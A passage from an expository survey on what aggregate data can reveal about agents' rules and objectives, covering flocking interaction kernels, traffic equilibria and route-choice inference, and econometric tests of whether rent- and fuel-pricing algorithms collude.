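| Alignment version with an extra response to one bird ahead | Good match |

In the best version, repulsion had a weight of 8.5, attraction 1.2, alignment 0.74 and the response to the bird ahead 0.08. The simulation did not match the real flock without that last response, even though its weight was about a hundredth of repulsion's.

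The weights are less certain than the tracking. The researchers chose them to reproduce the average arrangement of neighbours, not each bird's next movement, so Perna, Grégoire and Mann (2014) class the study as a collective-level approach in *On the duality between interaction responses and mutual positions*. The comparison is good evidence against the four rejected rules, but an untested rule that produces the same arrangement would fit just as well.

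### The simplest model

Mathematicians have studied what can be recovered in a simpler model, where each agent moves by the average of the influences of all the others. Li, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *On the identifiability of interaction functions in systems of interacting particles*, write it as

dxᵢ/dt = (1/N) Σⱼ φ(|xⱼ − xᵢ|) (xⱼ − xᵢ)/|xⱼ − xᵢ| + noise

Here xᵢ is the position of agent i, N is the number of agents, and the sum covers every agent j other than i. The fraction after φ is an arrow of length 1 pointing from agent i to agent j. The *influence function* φ depends only on the distance between them. Agents attract each other at distances where φ is positive and repel each other where it is negative. A position can be a place, an opinion or a price.

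Three agents on a line, without noise, show how an observer can find φ from their movements. The observer records them twice:

| Positions | Velocities |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | 0, 0 and 0 |
| 0, 1 and 3 | 1, 2 and −3 |

In the second row, the first agent is 1 from one neighbour and 3 from the other, so its velocity gives φ(1) + φ(3) = 3. The middle agent's velocity gives φ(2) − φ(1) = 6. The third agent's velocity adds no new equation because the three velocities always sum to zero, so this row gives two equations for three unknowns. The first row gives a third equation, φ(1) + φ(2) = 0, and the solution is φ(1) = −3, φ(2) = 3 and φ(3) = 6. The agents repel each other at a distance of 1 and attract each other at 2 and 3.

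Real tracks contain many distances and some noise, so researchers write φ as a weighted sum of simple functions, such as short line segments, and choose the weights that bring the predicted velocities closest to the observed ones. Because the predicted velocities depend linearly on φ, this is an ordinary least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points.

The agents in the example were never 5 apart, so the record gives no information about φ(5). Li and colleagues build this limit into their definition of identifiability, which covers φ only at distances the agents actually explore. Even at those distances, the effects of an error in φ might cancel out. Let h be the error. They show that it changes the agents' velocities by a mean square of

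((N − 1)/N²) A + ((N − 1)(N − 2)/N²) B

where A is the average of h² over the explored distances. B is positive if the errors from two different neighbours tend to push an agent the same way, and negative if they tend to oppose each other. The observer can identify φ if this sum is positive for every possible error. Li and colleagues prove that it is when influence is proportional to distance and the agents start from a normal distribution. They also prove it for some other influence functions in groups of three. Tang, Tuerkoen and Zhou (2024), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlocal Interaction Kernels in First-Order Systems*, show that stable recovery from positions and velocities is also possible when agents move on curved surfaces such as a sphere.

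The formula also shows why large groups are difficult. If B is zero and the error in φ has a typical size of 1, the error changes velocities by about 0.3 in a group of 10, but by only 0.03 in a group of 1,000. In an infinite population the first term vanishes, and the error can be detected only through B.

### When only the density is visible

For very large groups, an observer may know only how many agents are in each place at each time. As in a mean field game, the population density m then stands in for the individuals, although here the agents follow a fixed rule instead of choosing a best response. The density changes according to

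∂m/∂t = νΔm − div(mv)

where ν is the strength of the random movement and v(x, t) is the average influence on an agent at x from the whole population. An observer who knows ν can look for the φ whose v best explains how the density changed.

*Learning interaction kernels in mean-field equations of 1st-order systems of interacting particles* (Lang and Lu, 2020) estimates the interaction kernel φ by least squares from densities recorded on a grid of places and times. Lang and Lu tested the method on simulated models of opinions, granular material, and particles that repel at short range and attract at long range. In all three, the estimated φ reproduced the density very accurately. As the grid became finer, the estimates improved more slowly when the true φ had jumps or sharp changes.

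But an accurate density does not guarantee an accurate φ, because averaging over the population hides detail. Suppose the agents' positions along a line follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a regular ripple is added to φ. A ripple that repeats every 6 units of distance produces a ripple in v that is 58% as high, while one that repeats every 2 units produces a ripple only 0.7% as high. Recovering φ means reversing this shrinkage, so a measurement error of 0.01 in v that repeats every 2 units could become an error of 1.4 in φ.

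Such a problem is *ill-posed*, meaning that tiny errors in the data can cause large errors in the answer. Lang and Lu (2021), in *Identifiability of interaction kernels in mean-field equations of interacting particles*, show that recovering φ is well-posed with finitely many tracked agents but ill-posed with density data, where they say identifiability "barely holds". The usual remedy is *regularisation*, which penalises large or jagged functions. This stabilises the estimate, but the missing detail comes from the researcher's preference for smooth functions rather than from the agents.

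A similar difficulty arises when an observer records every position but doesn't know which agent is which, because the observer then cannot calculate velocities. *Learning interacting particle systems from unlabeled data* (2026) fits the equation for the density to the unlabelled snapshots, so it does not need to match individuals between them.

Agents may also respond to their surroundings. *A kernel method for the learning of Wasserstein geometric flows* (2025) analyses when outside forces and mutual influences can cancel in density data. For example, a population might gather because its members attract each other or because they are all attracted to the same feeding site. If each pull is proportional to distance and the population is already centred on the site, the density would be the same at every moment in both cases. A gust of wind that moved everyone to one side would distinguish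 the two cases, because only a population attracted to the site would come back.

*Inference of Interacting Kernel in the Mean-Field Regime* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves open the question of when an observer can recover φ from collective behaviour alone. Its theorem compares two ways to calculate which way to adjust a guess at φ to improve it, one using the density equation and the other using a simulation of N agents. The difference between the two results shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so four times as many agents halve it.

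They also ran an exploratory test with 4,000 simulated agents. Starting from coefficients of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, their search came close to a true φ with coefficients of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. However, the search compared the simulation with the data using only one number, a measure of how spread out the population was at the end. Other combinations of the three coefficients would have matched that number equally well, so the search's success depended on where it started.

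### Why a disturbed group reveals more

In the three-agent example, an observer who saw the agents only after they had settled at 0, 1 and 2 would learn only that φ(1) and φ(2) are equal and opposite. The true values are −3 and 3, but −300 and 300 would also fit, and so would zero for both. Moving the third agent to 3 reveals the strength of the influence, because the observer can see how fast the group returns.

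The distances between members also vary less in a settled group. When Mann used ten time steps from a mill instead of a random start, he learned more slowly about every parameter, and almost nothing about the interaction radius. All the particles in the mill were within range of each other, so the data contained no example of neighbours too far apart to interact. The data also gave much weaker evidence about whether particles respond to all neighbours within a fixed distance or to a fixed number of neighbours. Scattering real animals at random would disturb their natural behaviour, so Mann suggests moving fish through a series of differently shaped tanks.

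*Learning Interaction Kernels from Collective Steady States* (Hao, Maggioni and Zhong, 2026) still recovers influence functions from settled groups, using many independent snapshots. The agents' exact positions contain more information than their density because the influences on each agent must balance. In simulations of nine kinds of system, including flocks and mills, the method often recovered φ, though sometimes without its overall scale. A known outside force can determine the scale, since the agents' influence on each other must be strong enough to balance it.

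Noise can help for the same reason a disturbance does. One theorem by Li and colleagues covers three agents whose long-run distribution no longer changes. Random movement still keeps pushing the agents away from balance, so an observer who tracks them sees many small recoveries.

### A rule is not an objective

Even a rule that fits the data well can describe responses that never happened. Perna and colleagues simulated pairs of particles that followed the same winding path, either side by side or one behind the other. Each particle strayed randomly from its place and came back, without responding to its partner. The standard analysis still found attraction and repulsion between them. Particles side by side seemed to avoid collisions by turning, as pigeons do, while particles one behind the other seemed to avoid them by changing speed, as some fish do. The particle in front also seemed to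 lead, because it reached each bend first.

Measurement error alone can have this effect. If two birds sit still on a moving boat and a tracker records one too far to the left, the next record will probably show it further right, as though its neighbour had influenced it. Two sellers whose costs follow the same supplier's prices could also seem to follow each other.

If the responses are real, an observer can always rewrite the rule as something that looks like an objective. In the simplest model without noise, adding up φ over distance gives a function Φ, and each agent moves as if to reduce the average of Φ over its distances to the others. But this only restates the rule, much as a reward of 1 for every observed action restates a policy. It doesn't show whether the agent values those distances for their own sake or for something they lead to.

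*Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning for collective movement* (2022) models the movement of simulated particles and captive guppies as a long-term policy and infers the short-term rules behind it. But learning that a guppy prefers to be near others would not explain why it has that preference.

Lukeman and colleagues suggest several reasons for the scoters' spacing. Staying close together may protect them from gulls that steal their food, and following the bird ahead may lead them to mussels. Keeping some distance may stop them getting in each other's way when they dive. The birds also kept further from gulls than from each other, and their spacing changed between bouts of feeding, which a single fixed φ would not predict.

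Suppose a robot in a warehouse always stays two metres from the others. It may be avoiding collisions, seeking room to work, or copying the spacing its neighbours keep. A robot avoiding collisions could move closer if every robot slowed down, one seeking room to work could do so if its task needed less room, and one copying its neighbours could do so if they moved closer together. The same φ fits the original data under all three motives, and it predicts a two-metre gap even after any of these changes.

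## Do traffic counts reveal what drivers and routing systems value?

Unlike most models of flocks, which start from a rule, models of traffic start from an objective. They assume that each driver picks the route they consider best, and the unknown is what drivers try to avoid, such as long travel times, tolls or unpleasant roads. The data are usually aggregate, because a roadside sensor counts passing cars without recording where they came from or where they are going.

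### Traffic equilibrium

Suppose 2,000 cars an hour travel from a suburb to a city. The motorway takes 20 minutes when empty and longer as it fills up, while an older road always takes 30 minutes. If the motorway took 25 minutes, drivers on the older road would switch to it, and they would keep switching until it also took 30. At that point no driver could save time by changing route. Transport researchers call this a *Wardrop equilibrium*, which is a Nash equilibrium among drivers who each have a negligible effect on traffic.

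In a larger network at equilibrium, every route drivers use between two places takes no longer than any other route between them. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues, 2018) explains that this equilibrium minimises the sum of the areas under the roads' travel-time curves. If travel time on each road always rises with its traffic, this sum has a single minimum, so a given set of trips leads to only one possible count on each road.

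Different routes can still produce those same counts. Suppose 100 drivers go from A to C through B, and on each leg they can choose a toll road or a slower free road. Sensors count 50 cars on each of the four roads. It could be that 50 drivers paid both tolls and 50 paid neither, which would suggest that some value time much more than others. The counts would be the same if every driver paid exactly one toll.

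Origins and destinations are ambiguous too. If sensors count 100 cars between A and B and 100 between B and C, the same 100 drivers may have gone all the way, or 100 may have stopped at B while another 100 set out from there. Researchers record the number of trips between each pair of places in an *origin-destination matrix*, which often has far more entries than the network has roads. The largest Boston-area network that Zhang and colleagues studied has 1,122 pairs among its 34 zones but only 258 road links. *Statistical inference of travelers' route choice preferences with system-level data* (Guarda and Qian, 2022) notes that traffic counts do not uniquely determine the matrix even if every road has a sensor.

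Researchers who want to infer preferences therefore often take the matrix from another source. They use it much like endowments in the exchange economy, to establish what each group of drivers had to choose from.

### A one-dollar toll

Guarda and Qian illustrate the inference with two routes that take equal time, one with a $1 toll. They assume a *logit* model, in which all drivers have the same preferences and choose with the kind of noise described earlier for single agents. In this model, the logarithm of the ratio of toll users to other drivers equals the toll multiplied by a coefficient. If a sensor counts 27% of the traffic on the toll road, log(0.27/0.73) is about −1, so the coefficient is about −1 per dollar.

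The observer can't infer from the count how drivers value time, because the two routes take equally long. A second sensor on the free road wouldn't help either, because if the observer already knows the total number of drivers, they can calculate that the other 73% took that road.

The same count also fits a different population. Suppose 54% of drivers are indifferent to the toll and divide evenly between the routes, while the other 46% always avoid it. Then 27% of all drivers again pay the toll. If the toll rises to $2, the share who pay falls to 12% among identical drivers but stays at 27% in the mixed population. The city's revenue would fall slightly in the first case and double in the second.

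An error in the origin-destination matrix can cause the same confusion. Suppose that 73 of every 100 drivers take the free road, but 46 of those 73 are going somewhere the toll road does not reach. Only the other 54 drivers had a choice, and 27 of them, exactly half, paid the toll, so the correct coefficient for those 54 is zero.

### From two routes to a city

On a real network, drivers' choices also affect travel times. Guarda and Qian therefore alternate between calculating the equilibrium that a proposed set of coefficients would produce and adjusting the coefficients to bring the predicted counts closer to the observed ones.

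They tested the method on simulated traffic in a network of 76 road links modelled on Sioux Falls, South Dakota. The simulated drivers had coefficients of −1 per minute, −6 per dollar and −3 per intersection. They therefore valued a minute at a sixth of a dollar, or $10 an hour. This ratio is more meaningful than the coefficients, whose size also depends on how randomly the drivers choose routes.

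In repeated simulations with random errors of about 10% in the counts, the estimates were roughly correct on average. With sensors on half the links, the method detected real effects more than 80% of the time. Random errors in the origin-destination matrix did surprisingly little harm, but a matrix whose entries were all too high or all too low biased the coefficients. The simulated drivers all had the same preferences, which favoured the method, so the tests could not show how it performs when preferences differ.

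Guarda and Qian then applied the method to Fresno, California, using counts from one afternoon hour in October 2019 and another in October 2020. Only 141 of the network's 2,413 links had usable counts. Drivers seemed to avoid slow routes in both years. In 2019 they also seemed to avoid roads with more accidents and to prefer richer neighbourhoods, but neither effect was statistically significant in 2020.

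These estimates are much less reliable than those from simulated data. The typical error in the predicted counts was about half the average count. The search also reset coefficients with unexpected signs to zero, so the expected signs are weaker evidence than they appear. In the simplest model, the travel-time coefficient was −2.0 in 2019 and −2.5 in 2020. The algorithm's first stage moved in steps of 0.5 and its second stage found no improvement, so the two years differ by a single step.

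### Inferring what a road costs

An observer can try to infer the whole cost function instead of choosing a list of possible costs in advance. In *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium using Inverse Optimization*, Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2013) deliberately leave the meaning of cost vague so that it can include time, tolls and anything else drivers dislike.

For each proposed cost function, their method compares the total cost of the observed trips with what the total would be if every driver took the lowest-cost route at the observed level of congestion. The two totals are equal in equilibrium, so the method looks for a cost function that minimizes the difference. Feik and colleagues' test for games similarly adds up what each player could gain by deviating.

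A cost of zero on every road would be consistent with any traffic counts, just as a reward of zero is consistent with any behaviour. Zhang and Paschalidis (2017), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Travel Latency Cost Functions via Inverse Optimization*, rule this out by requiring the cost of an empty road to equal its known travel time. They extend the method to networks shared by cars and trucks, using only a weighted total of the two vehicle types on each road. In their experiments, each truck counts as two cars. This total may be enough to estimate how congestion slows traffic, but the separate equilibrium flows of cars and trucks are not guaranteed to be unique.

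Even with such restrictions, a flexible method may find infinitely many cost functions that fit. Bertsimas and his co-authors choose the smoothest one. They say they are trying to predict traffic and do not claim that the fitted function describes how the system works.

### Selfish or cooperative?

Zhang and colleagues used inverse optimisation to estimate how much time drivers around Boston waste by each choosing the route that is best for them. They measured this with the *price of anarchy*, the total travel time when drivers choose this way divided by the lowest total a central planner could achieve.

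They used a traffic model to convert average speeds, recorded for every minute of 2012 on more than 13,000 road segments, into flows. They then estimated the origin-destination matrix and how travel time rises with traffic, and calculated the planner's best routes. For the evening peak in April 2012, the average price of anarchy was about 1.5 in each of three overlapping networks, which means that a planner could cut total travel time by about a third. On some days the ratio exceeded 2.2 in one of the networks.

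This calculation assumes that the observed drivers were selfish. If the observer doesn't know the true cost of each road, traffic counts can't confirm that assumption. Let t(x) be the travel time on a road that carries x cars, so that their total travel time is x t(x). One more car adds

t(x) + x t′(x)

where t′(x) is the rate at which travel time rises with traffic. The first term is the new car's own travel time, and the second is the delay it causes to everyone else. As with the two marketplaces, selfish drivers equalise only the first term across the routes they use, while a planner who minimises total travel time equalises the whole sum. The planner's flows are therefore exactly those of selfish drivers on roads where the cost is t(x) + x t′(x).

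A standard congestion formula gives travel time as t₀(1 + 0.15z⁴), where t₀ is the time on an empty road and z is the traffic divided by the road's capacity. Under this formula, each additional driver adds a total of 0.6t₀z⁴ to other drivers' travel times. A planner minimizing total travel time counts this delay as well as the driver's own time, and so routes traffic as selfish drivers would if the formula were t₀(1 + 0.75z⁴). Selfish routing with a coefficient of 0.75 and system-optimal routing with a coefficient of 0.15 therefore produce the same traffic counts.

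Suppose the motorway in the first example has a capacity of 1,000 cars an hour and the true coefficient is 0.15. If drivers were selfish, 1,351 cars an hour would use it, while a planner would send only 904. An auditor who counts 904 cars an hour could explain that count in at least three ways. The last column of the table shows what would happen if roadworks added 5 minutes to the older road.

| Explanation | Cars on motorway | Minutes on motorway | Cars after roadworks |
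|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish drivers, coefficient 0.75 | 904 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Planner minimising total time, coefficient 0.15 | 904 | 22 | 1,000 |
| Selfish drivers, coefficient 0.15, and a motorway cost worth 8 minutes | 904 | 22 | 1,236 |

No change in the counts would distinguish the first two explanations, but measuring travel times would. A fast, underused motorway doesn't prove that a planner is routing the cars, though, because selfish drivers would also leave it underused if it had a toll or they disliked it for some other reason. The roadworks distinguish this case from the planner's, because the effect of the toll or dislike stays equivalent to 8 minutes while the delay that each car causes to others grows with traffic.

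Assuming the wrong behaviour could also lead to harmful advice. If a planner were already routing these cars and an analyst assumed that drivers were choosing their routes selfishly, the analyst would infer from the counts a coefficient of 0.75 and a price of anarchy of 1.09. The analyst would then recommend moving about 300 more cars to the older road, which would increase total travel time.

Zhang and colleagues propose that connected automated vehicles could cooperate to minimise total travel time, and that navigation apps could recommend the same routes to human drivers. They point out that an app would only need to replace t(x) with t(x) + x t′(x) in its existing calculation. An auditor could therefore face two fleets that use the same routing software but have different objectives, only because the software is given a different cost function in each.

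Two fleets of equal size sharing the roads would be an intermediate case if each minimised the total travel time of its own cars and ignored delays to the other fleet. Together they would behave like selfish drivers with a coefficient of 0.45 and would put 1,027 cars on the motorway. Similarly, an auditor who sees only a high price cannot tell whether costs or conduct caused it.

### Los Angeles

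Commuters choose where to work, how to travel there and which route to take. In *Learning Behavioral Parameters of Network Equilibrium Models from Aggregate Mobility Data*, Hong and Kim (2026) estimate all three choices for Los Angeles County from public data. They use the number of commuters between pairs of census tracts, the share of each tract's workers who use each mode of travel, such as driving or taking transit, and counts from 1,593 freeway detectors.

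The model has two kinds of unknown. Taste coefficients measure how much commuters care about things such as travel time or the number of jobs in an area. Three scale parameters measure how sharply people respond when choosing a workplace, a mode of transport and a route. The route parameter, λ, sets how strongly route choice responds to travel time.

The aggregate data do not identify these scales, because for any given scales the method finds taste coefficients that reproduce the observed averages, such as the average commuting distance. Within one level of choice, this is the same ambiguity between stakes and noise that arises with a single agent.

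Hong and Kim instead look for the scales that best predict where commuters work. They fit the taste coefficients to 2,250 tracts and test the predictions on commuters from another 225 tracts. They accept only scales for which the errors in transport shares and freeway counts are no larger than when every scale is 1.

| | All scales set to 1 | Scales chosen by prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace scale | 1 | 0.35 |
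| Transport scale | 1 | 1 |
| λ, per hour | 1 | 0.037 |
| Travel-time coefficient in transport choice, per hour | +0.618 | −0.305 |
| Commuters assigned to the correct pair of tracts | 78.5% | 80.4% |
| Average error in transport shares | 4.4 points | 4.1 points |

When the scales are set to 1, commuters seem to prefer slower transport, but with the chosen scales, an extra hour of travel lowers the odds of using a form of transport by 26%. Hong and Kim take this reversal as evidence that fixing the scales at the wrong values can produce implausible preferences. But the chosen scales improved the predictions only slightly and did not reduce the error in the freeway counts.

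The two versions give travel time a similar total effect on the choice of transport, even though its coefficient has opposite signs. Travel time affects that choice both through this coefficient and by making every route less attractive, by an amount that depends on λ. If a form of transport takes an hour longer on every route, its utility changes by 0.618 − 1, or −0.38, in the first version and by −0.305 − 0.037, or −0.34, in the second. The data constrain this total much more tightly than its split between transport choice and route choice.

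There are other reasons for caution about the chosen scales. A λ of 0.037 implies that making a route an hour slower reduces the odds of choosing it by only 4%, which is hard to believe. Hong and Kim also report the improvement on the same tracts they used to choose the scales. The commuting data do not record the form of transport, so they applied each home tract's shares to all its destinations, apart from trips too long to walk or cycle. The data therefore can't show whether people from the same tract drive to one workplace and take the train to another. Hong and Kim leave open whether their estimates would agree with those from household surveys.

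### Following drivers from day to day

Records of individual journeys can resolve some of these ambiguities. If the identical drivers in the toll example make an independent choice each day, about 4% will avoid the toll road on ten trips in a row, compared with 46% of drivers in the mixed population. An observer who followed drivers for two weeks could tell the populations apart without changing the toll.

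Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics*, study what traffic records reveal about how commuters learn. They note that different patterns of routes, and possibly different behaviour, can produce the same road counts. In their model, each commuter keeps an estimate of how long each route takes. After each day, the commuter moves this estimate a fraction η of the way towards the actual time, then chooses a route by a logit rule with sensitivity θ. Wu and colleagues prove that an observer with records of individual journeys can identify η, θ and the probability of not travelling, if the records cover at least three days and travel times differ enough from what commuters first expected.

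The third day is necessary because learning quickly and caring a lot about time have similar effects at first. Suppose commuters initially expect two routes to take equally long, but one is 10 minutes slower every day. If η is 0.5 and θ is 0.2 per minute, 27% of those who travel choose the slower route on the second day. The share is the same if η is 0.2 and θ is 0.5 per minute. On the third day, it falls to 18% in the first case and 14% in the second.

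Privacy rules often require researchers to work with anonymised journeys, and Wu and colleagues extend their method to such data. How much information anonymity removes depends on what the observer wants to know. If all commuters share the same η and θ, the likelihood depends only on how many people chose each route each day, so their identities add no information. But if commuters differ and the observer can't link one day's journeys to the next, the contrast between 4% and 46% in the toll example disappears.

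Wu and colleagues also applied their approach to laboratory experiments and to journeys in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They found that Ann Arbor commuters learned from day to day and that the number of people travelling varied substantially. The model assumes that people learn only between days, so it was inadequate in the laboratory when participants received information during the journey.

The model also assumes that each traveller chooses independently, which would be a serious mistake with a coordinated fleet. In the motorway example, a fleet that minimised total travel time would send 1,096 cars an hour along the 30-minute road every day, while the other 904 took 22 minutes. Applying the model to these journeys would suggest that the travellers hardly cared about time.

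## Do high prices show that pricing algorithms are colluding?

A high price may reflect high costs instead of collusion, as the two-seller market with a price of 8 showed. Suppose two firms face demand P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the total number of units sold, and they sell a total of 40 units at a price of 60. Each firm could be choosing how much to sell to maximise its own profit at a unit cost of 40, or the two could be a cartel maximising joint profit at a unit cost of 20.

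Researchers rarely observe true costs, so economists have looked for ways to separate cost from conduct using prices and quantities alone.

### Cost or conduct?

Suppose a change in the price of a substitute makes demand P = 140 − 2Q. The new demand curve still passes through a price of 60 and sales of 40, but it is steeper, so selling one unit fewer raises the price by 2 instead of 1. Both the competing firms and the cartel gain by selling less, but the cartel gains more because it counts the benefit to both firms. The price rises to 73.3 if the firms are competing and to 80 if they are a cartel.

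Bresnahan (1982), in *The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified*, used rotations like this one to show that market data can reveal conduct even if nobody has data on costs or profits. His argument uses an equation that covers many kinds of conduct:

P + θQP′(Q) = MC

Here P′(Q) is the slope of the demand curve, MC is the cost of producing one more unit, and θ measures market power. θ is 0 if firms take the price as given, 1 if they act as a cartel, and 1/2 if two identical firms compete in quantities. In the original market, the equation becomes 60 − 40θ = MC, so any θ from 0 to 1 is consistent with the price of 60 for some MC between 20 and 60.

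Some changes in demand are less useful than a rotation. The table adds a third explanation, in which the firms compete but each unit costs more to make than the last. One more unit costs a firm 20 plus the number of units it already makes.

| Demand | Competing, unit cost 40 | Competing, rising cost | Cartel, unit cost 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 100 − Q | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| P = 120 − Q | 66.7 | 70 | 70 |
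| P = 100 − 2Q | 60 | 54.3 | 60 |
| P = 140 − 2Q | 73.3 | 71.4 | 80 |

In the second row, every buyer is willing to pay 20 more, and the competing firms with rising costs charge the same price as the cartel. In the third row, the market has lost half its customers, and the competing firms with a constant cost charge the same price as the cartel. An auditor who saw only one of these two changes could mistake competing firms for a cartel. The rotation in the last row distinguishes the cartel from both kinds of competing firms.

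For decades, economists relied on a more general condition that Lau published alongside Bresnahan's paper. It said, with one exception, that conduct cannot be identified if everything that changes demand does so through a single combined index. Matsumura and Otani (2026), in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, show that this is wrong, because demand can depend on a single index and still rotate. They prove that, apart from a special case, conduct is unidentifiable exactly when demand has the form

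P = Q^α r(X) + s(Q)

where X is whatever changes demand, and r and s can be any suitable functions. The second row of the table is an example with α = 0, and the third is an example with α = 1. A single variable need not produce the rotation, since a combination of changes can do so. Their theorem assumes that the observer already knows the demand curve, that the things that change demand do not also change costs, and that no unseen shocks affect the market.

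### How modern tests work

Most sellers offer products that differ from one another, so one demand curve is not enough. Berry and Haile's *Identification in Differentiated Products Markets Using Market Level Data* extends Bresnahan's idea to such markets. A researcher first estimates how buyers respond to every product's price, then works out the markup each theory of conduct implies. Subtracting this markup from the price gives an implied cost. If the theory is right, the implied cost should be unrelated to anything that affects markups but not costs.

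Suppose that after the rotation in the example, the price rises from 60 to 80 and sales fall from 40 to 30. The cartel theory implies a markup of 40 before the change and 60 after it, so the cost is 20 both times. The competitive theory implies markups of 20 and 30, so the cost would have to rise from 40 to 50. The firms' costs did not change, so the auditor should reject the competitive theory.

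Such a test needs outside variation, which economists call an *instrument*. *Testing Firm Conduct* (Duarte, Magnolfi and colleagues, 2023) lists possible sources, including rivals' costs, the number and features of rival products, and the characteristics of local buyers. An instrument must change markups without being related to unseen changes in cost. A new shop nearby would qualify if it took customers from existing shops, but not if it also bid up their workers' wages.

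Duarte and his co-authors compare two ways to test theories of conduct with instruments. The first tests whether a theory fits the data in absolute terms. With a large enough dataset, this test will reject even the true theory if the demand model is slightly wrong. The second tests which of two theories fits better. It can still favour the true theory when the demand model is imperfect, but it can also favour the better of two wrong theories.

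Weak instruments are a common problem. If half the customers left the market in the example, both theories would imply unchanged costs, so the test could not tell them apart. When Duarte and colleagues tested five theories about how yogurt makers and retailers set prices, some commonly used instruments had essentially no power to distinguish them. The tests with strong instruments all supported the theory that manufacturers set the retail prices.

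These tests can detect a change in conduct even when costs are unknown. Bresnahan's *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry* (1987) tested whether a price war explained a sudden change in the car market in 1955. A model of collusion fitted the data best in 1954 and 1956, and a model of competition fitted best in 1955.

Whether high prices indicate collusion also depends on the estimated demand. Lozada (2023), in *The Perils of Antitrust Econometrics*, criticizes antitrust economists for often treating market demand as if it came from one representative consumer. Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu showed that the combined demand of many rational consumers need not behave like the demand of one.

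### Apartment rents

Some American landlords use software that recommends rents. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) tests whether landlords using the same software set rents as though each were maximising its own profit or all were maximising their joint profit. Calder-Wang and Kim identified the management companies that used the software from old industry surveys, press releases and social media profiles, then matched these companies to rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the apartment buildings in their data used the software.

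Comparing rents in buildings with and without the software would not have shown whether it was colluding, because software can also raise rents by reacting faster to demand. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords with the software charged less than similar landlords without it and filled more apartments. During the recovery, they charged more and filled fewer. The lower rents in the recession are good evidence that the software made prices more responsive to demand, which does not necessarily harm renters.

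Calder-Wang and Kim next compared neighbourhoods and found that the software's users charged higher rents and had more empty apartments where more nearby buildings used the same software. Faster reactions alone should move rents and occupancy in the same direction, so this pattern suggests coordination. But higher costs in those neighbourhoods could also have caused it.

To separate the effects of costs on rents from those of landlords' conduct, they estimated renters' demand in ten cities. They allowed for differences in income, age and family size instead of assuming a single representative renter, but they still had to make assumptions about how people choose apartments. If a typical building raises its rent by 1%, it loses about 3.3% of its demand. If all the apartment buildings in the data do so together, they lose only 1.3%, which is why coordination is profitable.

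Their instruments relied partly on how closely each apartment resembled its rivals in age, number of bedrooms and quality. An apartment with many close substitutes should have a lower markup, but its rivals' features should not affect its own costs. The table compares the fit of joint-profit and own-profit pricing. A positive number means joint-profit pricing fitted better, and a number above 1.96 is statistically significant.

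| Landlords using | Period | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage's software | 2009–2017 | 2.93 |
| LRO, a rival program | 2009–2017 | 2.67 |
| Either program, after RealPage bought LRO | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |

The test found no significant evidence of coordination between users of the two programs before the purchase. A general peculiarity of the rental market is therefore a less likely explanation, since it would probably have affected both groups together. Common ownership is also an unlikely explanation, because ownership was widely spread and the results for 2009 to 2017 held when Calder-Wang and Kim treated buildings under the same management company as one competitor.

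They estimate that joint-profit pricing implied an average markup $25 a month higher than own-profit pricing did in 2019. For the 4.2 million apartments using the software nationwide, this comes to about $105 million a month. Their annual total of $1.5 billion seems too high, since twelve months at this rate would be $1.26 billion. The $25 is the difference between two models' markups, not a measured fall in rent when landlords stopped using the software.

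In *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue that landlords have little to gain from coordination because nearly full buildings cannot take many tenants from a neighbour that raises its rent. American apartments were 94.3% occupied in February 2026. Two of the article's four authors have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases. The argument could explain why the estimated effect is only about 1.5% of rent, but a small gain from coordination does not show that landlords were competing.

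A more serious objection to the test is that a landlord acting alone can also gain by leaving an apartment empty. Renting it today means giving up the chance of a higher-paying tenant next month, so an independent landlord may charge more and accept some vacancies. Calder-Wang and Kim allow costs to rise as a building fills up, but their model is static, and they warn against using it where such timing matters a lot. Their test could give the wrong answer if the value of waiting varied with their instruments, for example because landlords whose apartments had few close substitutes also faced more uncertain demand.

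Sharing information could also change rents without collusion. In a preliminary follow-up, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) set out to find every level of cost that could explain the rents if no landlord used the threat of later punishment, whatever landlords knew about one another. This set of costs corresponds to the feasible set in earlier sections. Finding that landlords' costs lay outside it would be much stronger evidence of collusion than finding that one collusive model fits the rents better than one competitive model.

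Even a perfect conduct test would not reveal what the software was built to maximise. Calder-Wang and Kim say they cannot tell how joint-profit prices arose. A programmer might have written joint profit into the software, or the software might have learned to coordinate by trial and error, or it might have underestimated how many tenants would leave if rents rose.

### German petrol stations

Researchers can also compare sellers before and after they adopt pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did this for German petrol stations, which must publish their prices. The software became widely available in 2017, but the researchers did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, as two of them explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). A station counted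 as an adopter if at least two of four measures changed abruptly within four weeks: how often it changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. About 20% of stations showed such changes, mostly in the middle of 2017.

A station might adopt software because it expects its market to change, so comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading. The researchers therefore used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that a brand's headquarters might help pay for the software. With this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins (price minus cost) by about 15%.

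The effect was much stronger for stations with local competitors than for local monopolies. Clark and Ershov report that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when every station adopted the software, compared with markets where none did. Doane and colleagues cite 28% for markets with two stations. If the software had only helped stations understand their customers, monopolies should have benefited too, so the comparison suggests that the software weakened competition.

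Stations in markets where every station had adopted a pricing algorithm were also more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Matching a cut immediately removes the reward for undercutting, as a punishment would. The researchers identified adopters by their faster responses to rivals, which weakens this evidence but cannot explain why only the response to price cuts changed.

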